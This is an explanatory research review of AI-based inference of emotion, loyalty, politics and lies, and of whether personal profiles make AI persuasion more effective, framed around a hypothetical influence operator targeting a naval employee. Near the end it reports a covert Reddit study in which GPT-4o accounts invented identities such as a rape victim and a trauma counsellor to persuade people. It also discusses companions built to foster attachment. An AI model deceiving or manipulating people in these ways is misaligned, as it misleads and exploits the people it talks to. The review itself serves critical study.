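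Li, Zhou and colleagues found that human readers judged writers' emotions better when they were demographically similar to the writers. Telling an LLM about the writer's background helped only marginally. Having a more varied group of people label the training data might therefore help more than adding the writer's age and sex to each request.

### What context adds

Barrett's best-known example is a photograph of a woman with her eyes pinched shut and her mouth wide open, apparently screaming in terror. The full picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A program given only the face would probably mistake her expression for terror, as most people do. A general model has a good chance of getting it right if the image also includes the court, or if the model can identify Williams and has data on the match result.

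To test how context affects human judges, Le Mau and colleagues had some participants rate the actors' faces alone and others rate the same faces together with the scenarios. Participants' judgments of what a face expressed depended on the scenario.

Context helps partly by changing how likely an emotion is before anyone looks at the face. Suppose that calm people at Ilse's base scowl 5% of the time and angry people 25%. If one person in 20 is angry, a scowl raises the chance of anger from 5% to about 21%. But if Ilse has just learned that she must work a fourth weekend, the chance that she is angry might already be 50%, and a scowl would raise it to 83%. The scowl is equally informative in both cases, and the second estimate is more accurate mainly because the analyst knew about the weekend.

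Expressions also seem to be more revealing in some settings than in others. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis*, the intensity of players' positive feelings after winning a point correlated at 0.58 with how strongly they expressed them, and the intensity of their negative feelings after losing a point correlated at 0.64. These correlations compared the same player at different moments, and anyone watching already knew who had won the point. An observer therefore only had to judge how strong the feeling was, which is easier than telling joy from despair by the face alone.

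General models avoid two of the objections to face classifiers. They can use words, surroundings and earlier events as well as the face, and they can answer "probably concentrating" instead of picking one of eight emotions. Barrett and colleagues warned that reading feelings from facial movements alone is "at best incomplete" and may have no validity at all, however sophisticated the program. They were more hopeful about combining many kinds of evidence.

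The other objections still apply. There is no independent measure of what Ilse feels, and she can hide it, as even preschool children can. In experiments, they smiled and said thank you when an adult gave them a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses. A model given only the information that a child had received a present and smiled could reasonably infer that the child was happy.

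Context can also make a model seem more perceptive than it is. Given the information that someone's father has died, a model will probably label the person sad, and the label will usually be right. But the model could produce the same label without seeing the person, and it would be wrong about someone who mostly felt relief. The label would add little to what most influence operators already know about how people typically react to bereavement.

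Researchers could test whether a model infers what a person feels or only describes the typical reaction to their situation. They could give the model the situation alone, the face or voice alone, and then both, and compare each set of answers with what people said they felt. If adding the face or voice to the situation made the answers no more accurate, the model would only be describing the typical reaction. The test should include people who reacted in unusual ways, because a model that relies on typical reactions will be wrong about them most often.

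Barrett and colleagues suggest studying individuals closely across many situations, using video, bodily measurements and the person's own account of how they felt. A system trained on months of such data might learn that a particular person laughs when upset. The same data would appeal to employers, though EU law largely bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. An outside operator with only one post, one voice note and one photograph can't learn that person's habits, and would have to assume that they laugh for the same reasons as other people.

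## Loyalty, political leaning and deception

If a friend asked Ilse how she felt on Sunday evening, she would probably answer honestly. But if a security officer asked whether she was loyal to the navy, she would say yes whether she was loyal or selling documents. Nobody has a good way to check a guess about loyalty, so researchers have instead tested related questions, mainly which party people prefer and whether they are lying.

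### Why loyalty is so hard to test

Loyalty is a disposition to maintain an attachment even when doing so requires sacrifice, so it shows only when someone has a reason to give the attachment up. Most supply clerks never get an offer from a foreign intelligence service, so twenty years of clean service is consistent with a clerk who would have refused one or accepted it. A clerk's response may also depend on the kind of pressure, since someone who would turn down money might give in to a threat against a child.

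Training a model to detect disloyalty requires examples, but few organisations have more than a handful of confirmed traitors, and those may have been caught because they were careless. There is also no agreed questionnaire for measuring loyalty.

Anyone building a loyalty detector is therefore likely to use something easier to observe, such as party preference, dissent, dissatisfaction or group membership. But a civil servant can vote against a government and still serve it faithfully. People who openly disagree with a leader or policy often care a great deal about the institution. Dissatisfied employees may only be tired of working weekends. Membership of a group, such as a religious minority or people with relatives abroad, is not an attitude.

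Suppose a naval base employs 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have family abroad. Ten employees are disloyal, one with family abroad and nine without, so foreign relatives have no bearing on disloyalty. The security office doesn't know who the ten are, so it trains a model on supervisors' reports of "concerning" colleagues. Supervisors are wary of foreign ties and have reported 10% of the staff with family abroad (100 people) but only 2% of everyone else (180 people).

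A model that reproduces these reports perfectly will rate employees with family abroad as five times as risky as their colleagues. Employees with family abroad make up a tenth of the staff but will receive more than a third of the flags. Deleting the record of who has relatives abroad may not help, because a model can often infer it from someone's language or holiday posts.

If supervisors also report people who complain, the model would learn to treat complaints as a sign of disloyalty. Ilse's post about her third weekend at work would then count against her. A competent spy would take care to seem content, so the model could miss them. As with biased emotion labels, testing the model against more of the supervisors' reports wouldn't reveal the problem.

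### Political leaning in writing

Party preference is easier to study because many people state it openly. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 self-described Republicans and Democrats on the debating site Debate.org. Two models, GPT-4o and the small open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, predicted each writer's party from single arguments and gave each prediction a confidence score from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the highest-confidence predictions for each person.

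GPT-4o scored 0.685 on the F1 scale using only arguments that members had filed under topics other than politics. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect model would score 1. Arguments about politics raised the score only to 0.750. Religion was almost as revealing, at 0.742, while sport, music, fashion and films were much less so. Some of the clues were indirect, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift, names that have acquired political associations in the United States.

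The "non-political" topics included economics and society, where people may well argue about taxes or abortion. Lee and colleagues therefore used trained classifiers to remove texts that might be explicitly political, and both models still did well.

GPT-4o scored higher on Reddit, with 0.799 on comments from non-political forums and 0.829 on comments from political ones. But the researchers chose Reddit users whose comments had won approval in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats, rather than users who had stated a party, so the sample consisted of committed partisans. Five people who read samples of these users' comments were right 85% of the time on average, and 92% by majority vote. Neither test included moderates or people with no interest in politics. A model that must answer "Republican" or "Democrat" would still assign them to a party.

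GPT-4o did little better than chance on the texts where its confidence ratings were lowest and scored above 0.8 where they were highest. A campaign could use these ratings to write only to people whose leaning seems clear, but an investigator who wants to know about one employee has to work with whatever that employee has written. For a single text, GPT-4o's average score was only 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where a "text" was everything a person had posted in one forum.

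### Political leaning in faces

There is fairly good evidence of a weak link between people's faces and their politics. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Canada and Britain. He used an existing face-recognition program to convert each tightly cropped face into 2,048 numbers, then a regression to find which numbers went with calling oneself liberal or conservative.

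The program told the liberal from the conservative 72% of the time when given one of each from the largest group, American users of the dating site. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks. When both faces in a pair matched on age, gender and ethnicity, the program's accuracy was still between 65% and 71%, depending on the sample, so those traits explained only part of the result.

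Choosing between two faces is easier than judging one. By a standard conversion, choosing correctly in 72% of pairs corresponds to judging about 66% of single faces correctly, if liberals and conservatives are equally common. Real populations also include people who are neither liberal nor conservative. Kosinski left out the roughly half of the dating site's users who described themselves as centrist, libertarian, green or something else, or did not know.

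How people posed was one clue, because liberals tended to face the camera more directly. Head position alone was enough to get 58% of pairs right. Adding facial expression, glasses and facial hair raised this only to 59%, so the program was using something else as well. Kosinski acknowledged that better measurements of such changeable features might explain the whole effect.

Kosinski and other colleagues tested this in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023). They photographed 591 people, who sat upright against a neutral background, looked straight at the camera, breathed out and relaxed their faces. The researchers cropped each picture from the hairline to the chin and statistically removed the influence of age, gender and ethnicity from the participants' answers about their politics. The program's predictions still had a correlation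 of 0.22 with the adjusted answers.

With a correlation of 0.22, about 57% of the people the program rates as more liberal than the median really are. Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave a similar correlation (0.23), and adding the face raised it to 0.31. A single human rater did no better than chance, at 0.02. Averaging the ratings of eleven people gave 0.21, but only 145 of the photographs had that many ratings.

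The researchers then applied a version of the program to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, and the correlation fell to 0.13, or about 54% by the same conversion. Something in faces therefore seems to correlate weakly with political leaning even after controlling for demographics and pose, but nobody has established what it is. The analysis did not adjust for body weight or income, for example, both of which may affect how a face looks and be related to politics. An analyst with Ilse's photograph would learn about as much about her politics from her gender and age as from the rest of her face.

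### Lies in conversation

An interrogator might skip the profile, ask direct questions and look for signs of lying. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied how well people and models do at a similar task. Its researchers have run dozens of studies of AI and human influence over two years, with more than 80,000 participants, according to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

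In December 2026, the Japanese news site Gigazine reported the results of one of them, a guessing game with 5,060 conversations. One player held a personal fact, and the researchers told that player either to be truthful or to lie. Human guessers were right 53% of the time, and the best general model about 57%. An open-weight model the researchers had fine-tuned was right up to 74% of the time.

People did barely better than chance if they were choosing between two equally likely answers. The gain from fine-tuning is large, but players who lie because a researcher told them to have little to lose, and a model trained on one game may learn only how people lie in that game. Even if the 74% accuracy held in security work for honest and dishonest people alike, there would be about 350 false alarms for every correct one in the earlier example of 100,000 employees, 100 of them disloyal.

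Older research also found accuracy of about 74%. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 models that classify statements as true or false from their wording alone. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy on collections with equal numbers of lies and truths. Trained people who score statements by hand, for instance by looking for detail typical of real memories, reach about 70%. The team suspects that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which better software has not raised in 25 years.

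Even that average may be too high. Only 36 of the 289 reports in the wider review used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. About a quarter used hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid crowd workers. A model could do well on these by distinguishing travellers from crowd workers, much as a model might tell firefighters from students in the personality interviews.

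Models were on average nearly five percentage points less accurate when tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, and sometimes did no better than chance. For example, a model trained to spot lies about opinions could not spot lies about intentions. Security officers care mostly about intentions, so this failure matters more to them than the average drop in accuracy.

General LLMs given only a prompt did slightly worse than older statistical methods, while smaller language models trained for the task did slightly better. Loconte and colleagues finished searching for studies in March 2025, so their average is weak evidence about the newest models. General models did poorly in the UK game, which suggests that the pattern had not disappeared by late 2026.

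Tekip's *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes a Michigan State University study in which AI judges recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because they called most people liars.

*Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash could lean toward judging messages truthful or deceptive, depending on what it read. The study used 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon, in which players with secret roles try to work out who is on their side. Both sides have reason to lie, though 82% of the messages were truthful. When given the earlier dialogue from the game, the model classified 69.5% of messages correctly, up from 37.8% without it.

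Despite that apparently large improvement, balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on truths, rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. It is the more informative measure because always answering "true" would have been right 82% of the time. The separate rates for Gemini in the table follow from those published figures.

| Judge | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | Average of the two |
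|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges in the Michigan State study | 85.8% | 19.5% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, message alone | about 74% | about 30% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with earlier dialogue | about 26% | about 79% | 52.5% |

The extra context made Gemini more likely to judge messages truthful without making it noticeably better at telling lies from truths. An agency could easily mistake this for progress, especially if most of the people it tests are honest. The task is hard for people too, and Clay and colleagues struggled to label the messages correctly themselves.

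Adding a human reviewer may not help. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which involving people tended to make an otherwise accurate lie detector less accurate, and others in which people relied too heavily on the machine's advice.

### What the polygraph review found

Governments have long used the polygraph, which records bodily responses during questioning, to try to identify disloyal employees. In 2003 the National Research Council reviewed the evidence for it, paying particular attention to the screening of staff at US nuclear weapons laboratories. Most of the problems the council found would also affect an AI system.

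The council's conclusions depend on the kind of question. For questions about a specific incident, such as whether someone stole a particular file, it concluded that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, provided the people tested have no training in beating the test. It also thought that the published studies overestimated accuracy in practice.

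A screening examiner doesn't know what an employee might be hiding, so the questions have to be vague. Two people who once took the same harmless document home may disagree about whether that counts as mishandling secrets, and react differently when asked. An employee may believe she is lying when her answer is true. The council found no acceptable studies of screening and judged it almost certainly less accurate than questioning about specific incidents.

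The agencies also did not agree on what a correct result was. Sometimes they judged the polygraph by whether it could detect major security violations, and sometimes by whether it got people to admit violations of any size. None of them kept results in a form that would let anyone calculate accuracy. Tests of job applicants used past behaviour, such as drug use, to predict a different kind of future behaviour, such as revealing secrets. The council found neither a plausible theory nor evidence connecting the two.

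People can also consciously alter every bodily response that a polygraph measures. Serious spies have the most reason to learn how, and their employers may have the means to teach them. The same concern applies to a model that analyzes posts, because choosing what to write is easier than controlling sweating.

The council expected that a polygraph programme strict enough to catch most spies would implicate at least hundreds of innocent employees for each spy caught. It concluded that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it for screening federal employees.

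The council accepted that the polygraph might deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, but pointed out that these effects depend on people believing in the machine. It knew of no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real. An AI loyalty test could frighten people in the same way without measuring anything. The council was more worried that officials would also believe in the machine and relax other precautions for everyone who passed.

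The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, kept using the polygraph. In September 2003 its deputy secretary recommended limiting mandatory screening to people with regular access to the most sensitive information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). That would have cut the number of people subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false accusations, but a failed test becomes more trustworthy only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

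### Loyalty screening with AI

The most explicit claim to measure loyalty with AI came from the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in eastern China, which posted a video in mid-2022 to mark the Communist Party's anniversary. In the video, someone sits at a screen, takes a test and receives a score, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party*. The equipment combined measurements of facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity.

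News coverage described the equipment as a loyalty test, and The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people’s loyalty* called it "mind-reading". The institute described it partly in more modest terms, as measuring how well people concentrated on political education and how much of it they accepted and mastered. But the institute also claimed to measure how grateful people felt to the Party and how willing they were to follow it.

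Attention is a poor measure of loyalty. A devoted member might be bored after many lectures, while an infiltrator would have good reason to listen closely. Measurements of attention are also uncertain, because facial expressions are only loosely tied to what people feel.

The institute deleted the post after public criticism. Asia Financial, citing The Times, reported that the system had monitored 43 Party members on the research team, but the news reports give no accuracy figure. Testing colleagues might show that the equipment works and produces scores, but it could not show that the scores separate loyal people from disloyal ones unless the researchers knew that some of those colleagues were disloyal. There is no public evidence that the Party ever used the device to judge its members.

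In March 2025, the news outlet Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The department planned to cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Axios did not give an error rate for the reviews.

This task is narrower than judging loyalty because it concerns what people have said in public, but it carries much the same risk. A student may condemn Israel's conduct of the war, share a news report about Hamas or quote a slogan to criticise it. A program that relies on topic or vocabulary could flag all three, and Palestinian students would probably write about the subject more than most. The department could measure such errors by having independent reviewers label a random sample of accounts without knowing the program's results. The sample would need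 to include accounts the program had cleared, to show what it missed.

Claims about monitoring government staff are harder to verify. In April 2025, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said political appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency about AI monitoring of employees' communications. The appointees reportedly said that Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team was looking for language hostile to Musk or President Trump. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. The report included no technical description or accuracy figure, so it is uncertain whether the system even existed in that form.

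If it did, such a program might identify hostile language quite well, since the words are there in the text, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a measure of loyalty. An official who despises a president may still carry out lawful instructions and protect confidential files, and one who is passing documents to a foreign government would be unlikely to insult the president on a work account.

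## Experiments on whether profiles make messages more persuasive

A guess about a person that is too unreliable for judging their loyalty might still help someone decide how to word a message to them. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can change people's minds, and whether information about the recipient makes the systems more persuasive. They have rarely tested whether guesses about the recipient help as much as accurate information.

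### The same persuader with and without a profile

To measure what a profile adds, researchers have the same persuader argue for the same position with and without it, and randomly assign recipients to one version or the other. Suppose a chatbot given people's personality scores shifts their opinion of a policy by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the same chatbot without the scores shifts a similar group by 9.5. The profile then accounts for half a point of the 10-point shift.

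Two other comparisons are common, and both tend to overstate how much a profile helps. One compares a chatbot that has a profile with a person who doesn't, so the result also reflects the chatbot's other advantages. The other compares messages that match the recipient with messages that clash, such as an advertisement about parties shown to introverts. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 respond to a neutral message, 11 to a matching one and 8 to a clashing one. The matching message gets 38% more responses than the clashing one, but an operator who would otherwise have sent the neutral message gains only 10%.

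Tailoring also works only if different people respond best to different messages. If the same message works best on everyone at the naval base, even a perfect profile of Ilse would not help the operator choose better wording for her.

### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

The best-known field test is by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of volunteers who had shared their Likes and completed a 100-item personality questionnaire to find Likes that were typical of high or low scorers, such as "Making People Laugh" for extraverts and the science fiction series *Stargate* for introverts. This meant they inferred the personality of each person who saw an advertisement from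 a single Like.

In the first of three studies, the team wrote advertisements for a beauty retailer to suit either extraverted or introverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. The published counts give about 15 purchases per 100,000 women for matching advertisements and 10 for mismatched ones. A retailer may find those five extra sales worthwhile, but almost all the women who saw a matching advertisement bought nothing.

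The second study matched advertisements for a crossword app to people's openness. It reached 84,176 people, and those who saw a matching advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. Nearly all the effect came from people low in openness. Among people high in openness, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The third study compared a tailored advertisement for a puzzle game with the company's usual one, which is closer to what an advertiser would want to know. The game's likely players were rather introverted. The usual advertisement promised intense action, and the tailored one offered a way to relax after a hard day. About 0.37% of people installed the game after seeing the tailored version and 0.32% after seeing the usual one. With only one audience, it is hard to rule out that the tailored advertisement was simply better written, though Matz and colleagues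 report further analyses suggesting that this does not fully explain the difference.

Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's delivery system could have distorted the results. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members of it see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. *The A-B Test Deception*, a later paper on the same problem, explains that each advertisement can reach a different mix of users, optimised for that advertisement. The party-themed advertisement might go mostly to younger women and the quieter one to frequent online shoppers, even within the same audience. A difference in sales could then reflect who saw each advertisement rather than its content.

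In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and colleagues agreed that ad delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were very unlikely to explain these results. Their design offers some protection, because an advertisement that was better overall, or an audience that bought more, would have raised sales in both a matching and a clashing combination. The delivery system could produce a false matching effect only if it found keener buyers for the matching combinations than for the clashing ones.

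The platform's selection of who saw each advertisement may have affected the results. In the crossword study, the advertisement for open people reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and 8,926 in the other. The results held after the team adjusted for age, and in the second study for gender, but the platform may select on many things that researchers can't see. The studies make it plausible that matching advertisements to personality has an effect, but they don't establish how large it is.

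### Tailored messages written by a model

Writing separate advertisements for each personality used to take time. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used early versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 to write them from one-sentence prompts. They ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total.

In the first study, 120 people judged which advertisement was more effective in pairs of iPhone advertisements written for opposite ends of a trait, then completed a personality questionnaire. The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the advertisement for extraverts. The standardised effect, which can be read roughly like a correlation, was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness. The team found no effect for agreeableness. When they repeated the study with 471 people, the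 three effects fell to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20, as often happens when a larger sample follows a small one. Telling some participants beforehand that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

Studies of political advertisements found a similar result. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024) reports four UK studies of 440 to 804 people each. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements on a five-point scale, and gave higher ratings to those that matched their own openness. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), found that matched advertisements were still more persuasive when people were warned.

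These studies measured how people rated messages, and ratings are easier to influence than beliefs or behavior. An advertisement can seem tailored to a reader without changing their opinion. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That link is real, but loose enough that ratings could rise slightly without anyone changing their mind.

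Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also used GPT-4 to tailor political messages, and found no clear gain over untailored ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to demographic groups raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The paper suggests that the human writers did better in the second study because they wrote for their own demographic group rather than for several, as in the first.

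### A short debate and 77,000 conversations

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each kind were given the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating, which allowed the study to isolate the effect of the profile.

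The most quoted result is that GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than a human without them. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. GPT-4 without them had 22% higher odds than a human without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives GPT-4 with the facts about 49% higher odds than GPT-4 without them. With only 150 people debating each version, that advantage is barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). Humans who received the same facts were no more persuasive than humans without them.

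A much larger study found a much smaller benefit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal data, to compare their effects on the same scale. The table gives the average extra shift in opinion, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. It does not show what share of people changed sides.

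| Change to the persuader | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Open-weight model with replies chosen for persuasiveness | 2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
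| Commercial model with replies chosen for persuasiveness | 0.6 |
| Personal data about the recipient | 0.4 |

The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data increased the effect by only about a twentieth. The team put the data in the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included it, and used it to choose between possible replies. None of these methods added more than one point.

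The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with modest equipment could therefore gain far more from records of what has persuaded other people than from a profile of the target.

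The models that made the most factual claims shifted opinion most, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of movement. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Fitting an argument to the audience's moral values, which psychologists have often recommended, shifted opinion less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

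Several differences between the studies could explain why personal data helped so much more in the debates. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages. With so little room, a model has to choose an argument, and information about its opponent's politics may help it choose well. A model without that limit can try many arguments and let the recipient respond to whichever appeals. The larger effect in the debates could also be partly due to chance, since an effect that barely reaches significance in a small sample often turns out smaller in a large one.

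The *Science* experiments may also understate how useful a profile is before a conversation starts. People reveal things about themselves as they argue, so even the chatbot without personal data soon had some information about them. The personal data covered participants' opinions, demographics and political leanings, but not personality scores or emotions. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that such facts do little to make a long political conversation more persuasive, but weaker evidence about psychological profiles.

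### AI against professional persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. Most of the research it reviewed had people judge a single message, and only one study had explicitly tested personalisation. Newer models have since done much better in real conversations.

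In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled groups of people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. On policy questions, the AI shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for a £1,000 prize.

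The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI for two four-hour sessions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points. It normally sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The two did equally well only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length.

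The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. The experiment shows that speed and length together produced the AI's advantage. The evidence that the claims themselves produced it is correlational, but it fits the *Science* results. The human persuaders were also slower than they might be in practice, because the platform blocked pasting and did not let them type while waiting for a reply. An operator who could paste prepared answers would be at less of a disadvantage.

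The AI won these contests on policy by supplying information, the one strategy the team prescribed for every recipient. If personality strongly affected who responds to such arguments, the AI's lead should have varied widely between kinds of people. But the lead was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. Of 14 characteristics tested, only people's earlier opinion and their knowledge of the issue clearly changed its size. This suggests that tailoring would not bring large gains, though the evidence is indirect because the team did not test different messages on different personalities.

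In a final experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent years raising money for. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence of how people ordinarily donate.

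People also hold some views more firmly than others. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. Preferences moved by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 9.4 for policy issues in the UK. Most participants presumably already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

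### When the profile is a guess

Nearly all the tailoring experiments used people's self-reports. An operator who has only Ilse's post would have to infer her personality, and an inferred profile is less useful than an accurate one. In the larger iPhone study, questionnaire scores for extraversion predicted people's preferences at 0.29. If a model's guesses correlate with the questionnaire at 0.30, and relate to preferences only through extraversion, they would predict preferences at about 0.09.

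Wrong guesses can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, appeals tailored to a demographic group that the recipient did not belong to consistently raised less money than generic appeals, perhaps because people saw that the message was meant for somebody else. An operator who is unsure about Ilse might therefore do better with a neutral message, as the earlier calculation for imperfect profiles also suggested.

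The most direct recent test of an inferred state is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and choose its tone accordingly. Participants did not know about this during the first two conversations. They rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements.

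Participants' opinions also shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but with so few participants the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

These results do not show that the model read anyone's feelings correctly. Wei and colleagues removed the instruction along with the signals, so either could have made the difference. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction and in 3% when it had only the signals. With sensing on, the model also asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might well make a chatbot more persuasive even without information about the listener's pulse.

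Researchers could test whether the benefit comes from the instruction to adapt by giving the model somebody else's heart rate and checking whether it persuades people just as well. They could test personality profiles in the same way, giving the same persuader the recipient's questionnaire scores, a model's guess at those scores, a stranger's scores or no scores, and comparing the results. None of the experiments described here included all four conditions.

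### Outside the paid conversation

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 policy experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Ilse would have no reason to spend that long reading a stranger's arguments about defence policy, and could stop after the first line. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. Writing the arguments costs almost nothing, so most of the money presumably goes on finding people to read them.

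Tailoring might be better at getting people's attention than at persuading them. A message that mentions weekend shifts could get Ilse to reply when a general one would not. The conversation experiments can't measure this benefit, because everyone in them had already agreed to talk. The Facebook studies come closer to measuring it, but matching messages to profiles raised clicks in only two of the three.

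University of Zurich researchers covertly tested GPT-4o on unpaid Reddit users by having it post in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, its accounts were more successful than 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so invented experience may explain some of the success. People who ask for counterarguments are also unusually open to persuasion.

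Most of the change in opinion fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A temporary shift may be enough to win a vote next week, but recruiting someone like Ilse as a source would require lasting influence.

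An operator could also try to influence someone through repeated conversations. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running studies at the UK's AI Security Institute in which people increasingly sought an AI companion's company while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking companions created the strongest attachment. The studies suggest how a chatbot might keep someone's attention for weeks, though people who are attached to a chatbot may not act on its advice. In other experiments that Wei and colleagues review, emotional language in conversations about charity changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

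Researchers have largely left fear and shame out of these experiments for ethical reasons. Wei and colleagues, for example, kept to everyday opinions, avoided personal health and money, and told participants about the deception afterwards. An operator who threatened to reveal a target's debts would be using coercion, which experiments on everyday opinions, such as views on school uniforms, do not measure. Average results for healthy, willing adults also do not establish how someone would respond when lonely, grieving or in a mental health crisis. Researchers have good reasons not to test profiling on people in these states, although it could be most dangerous for them.

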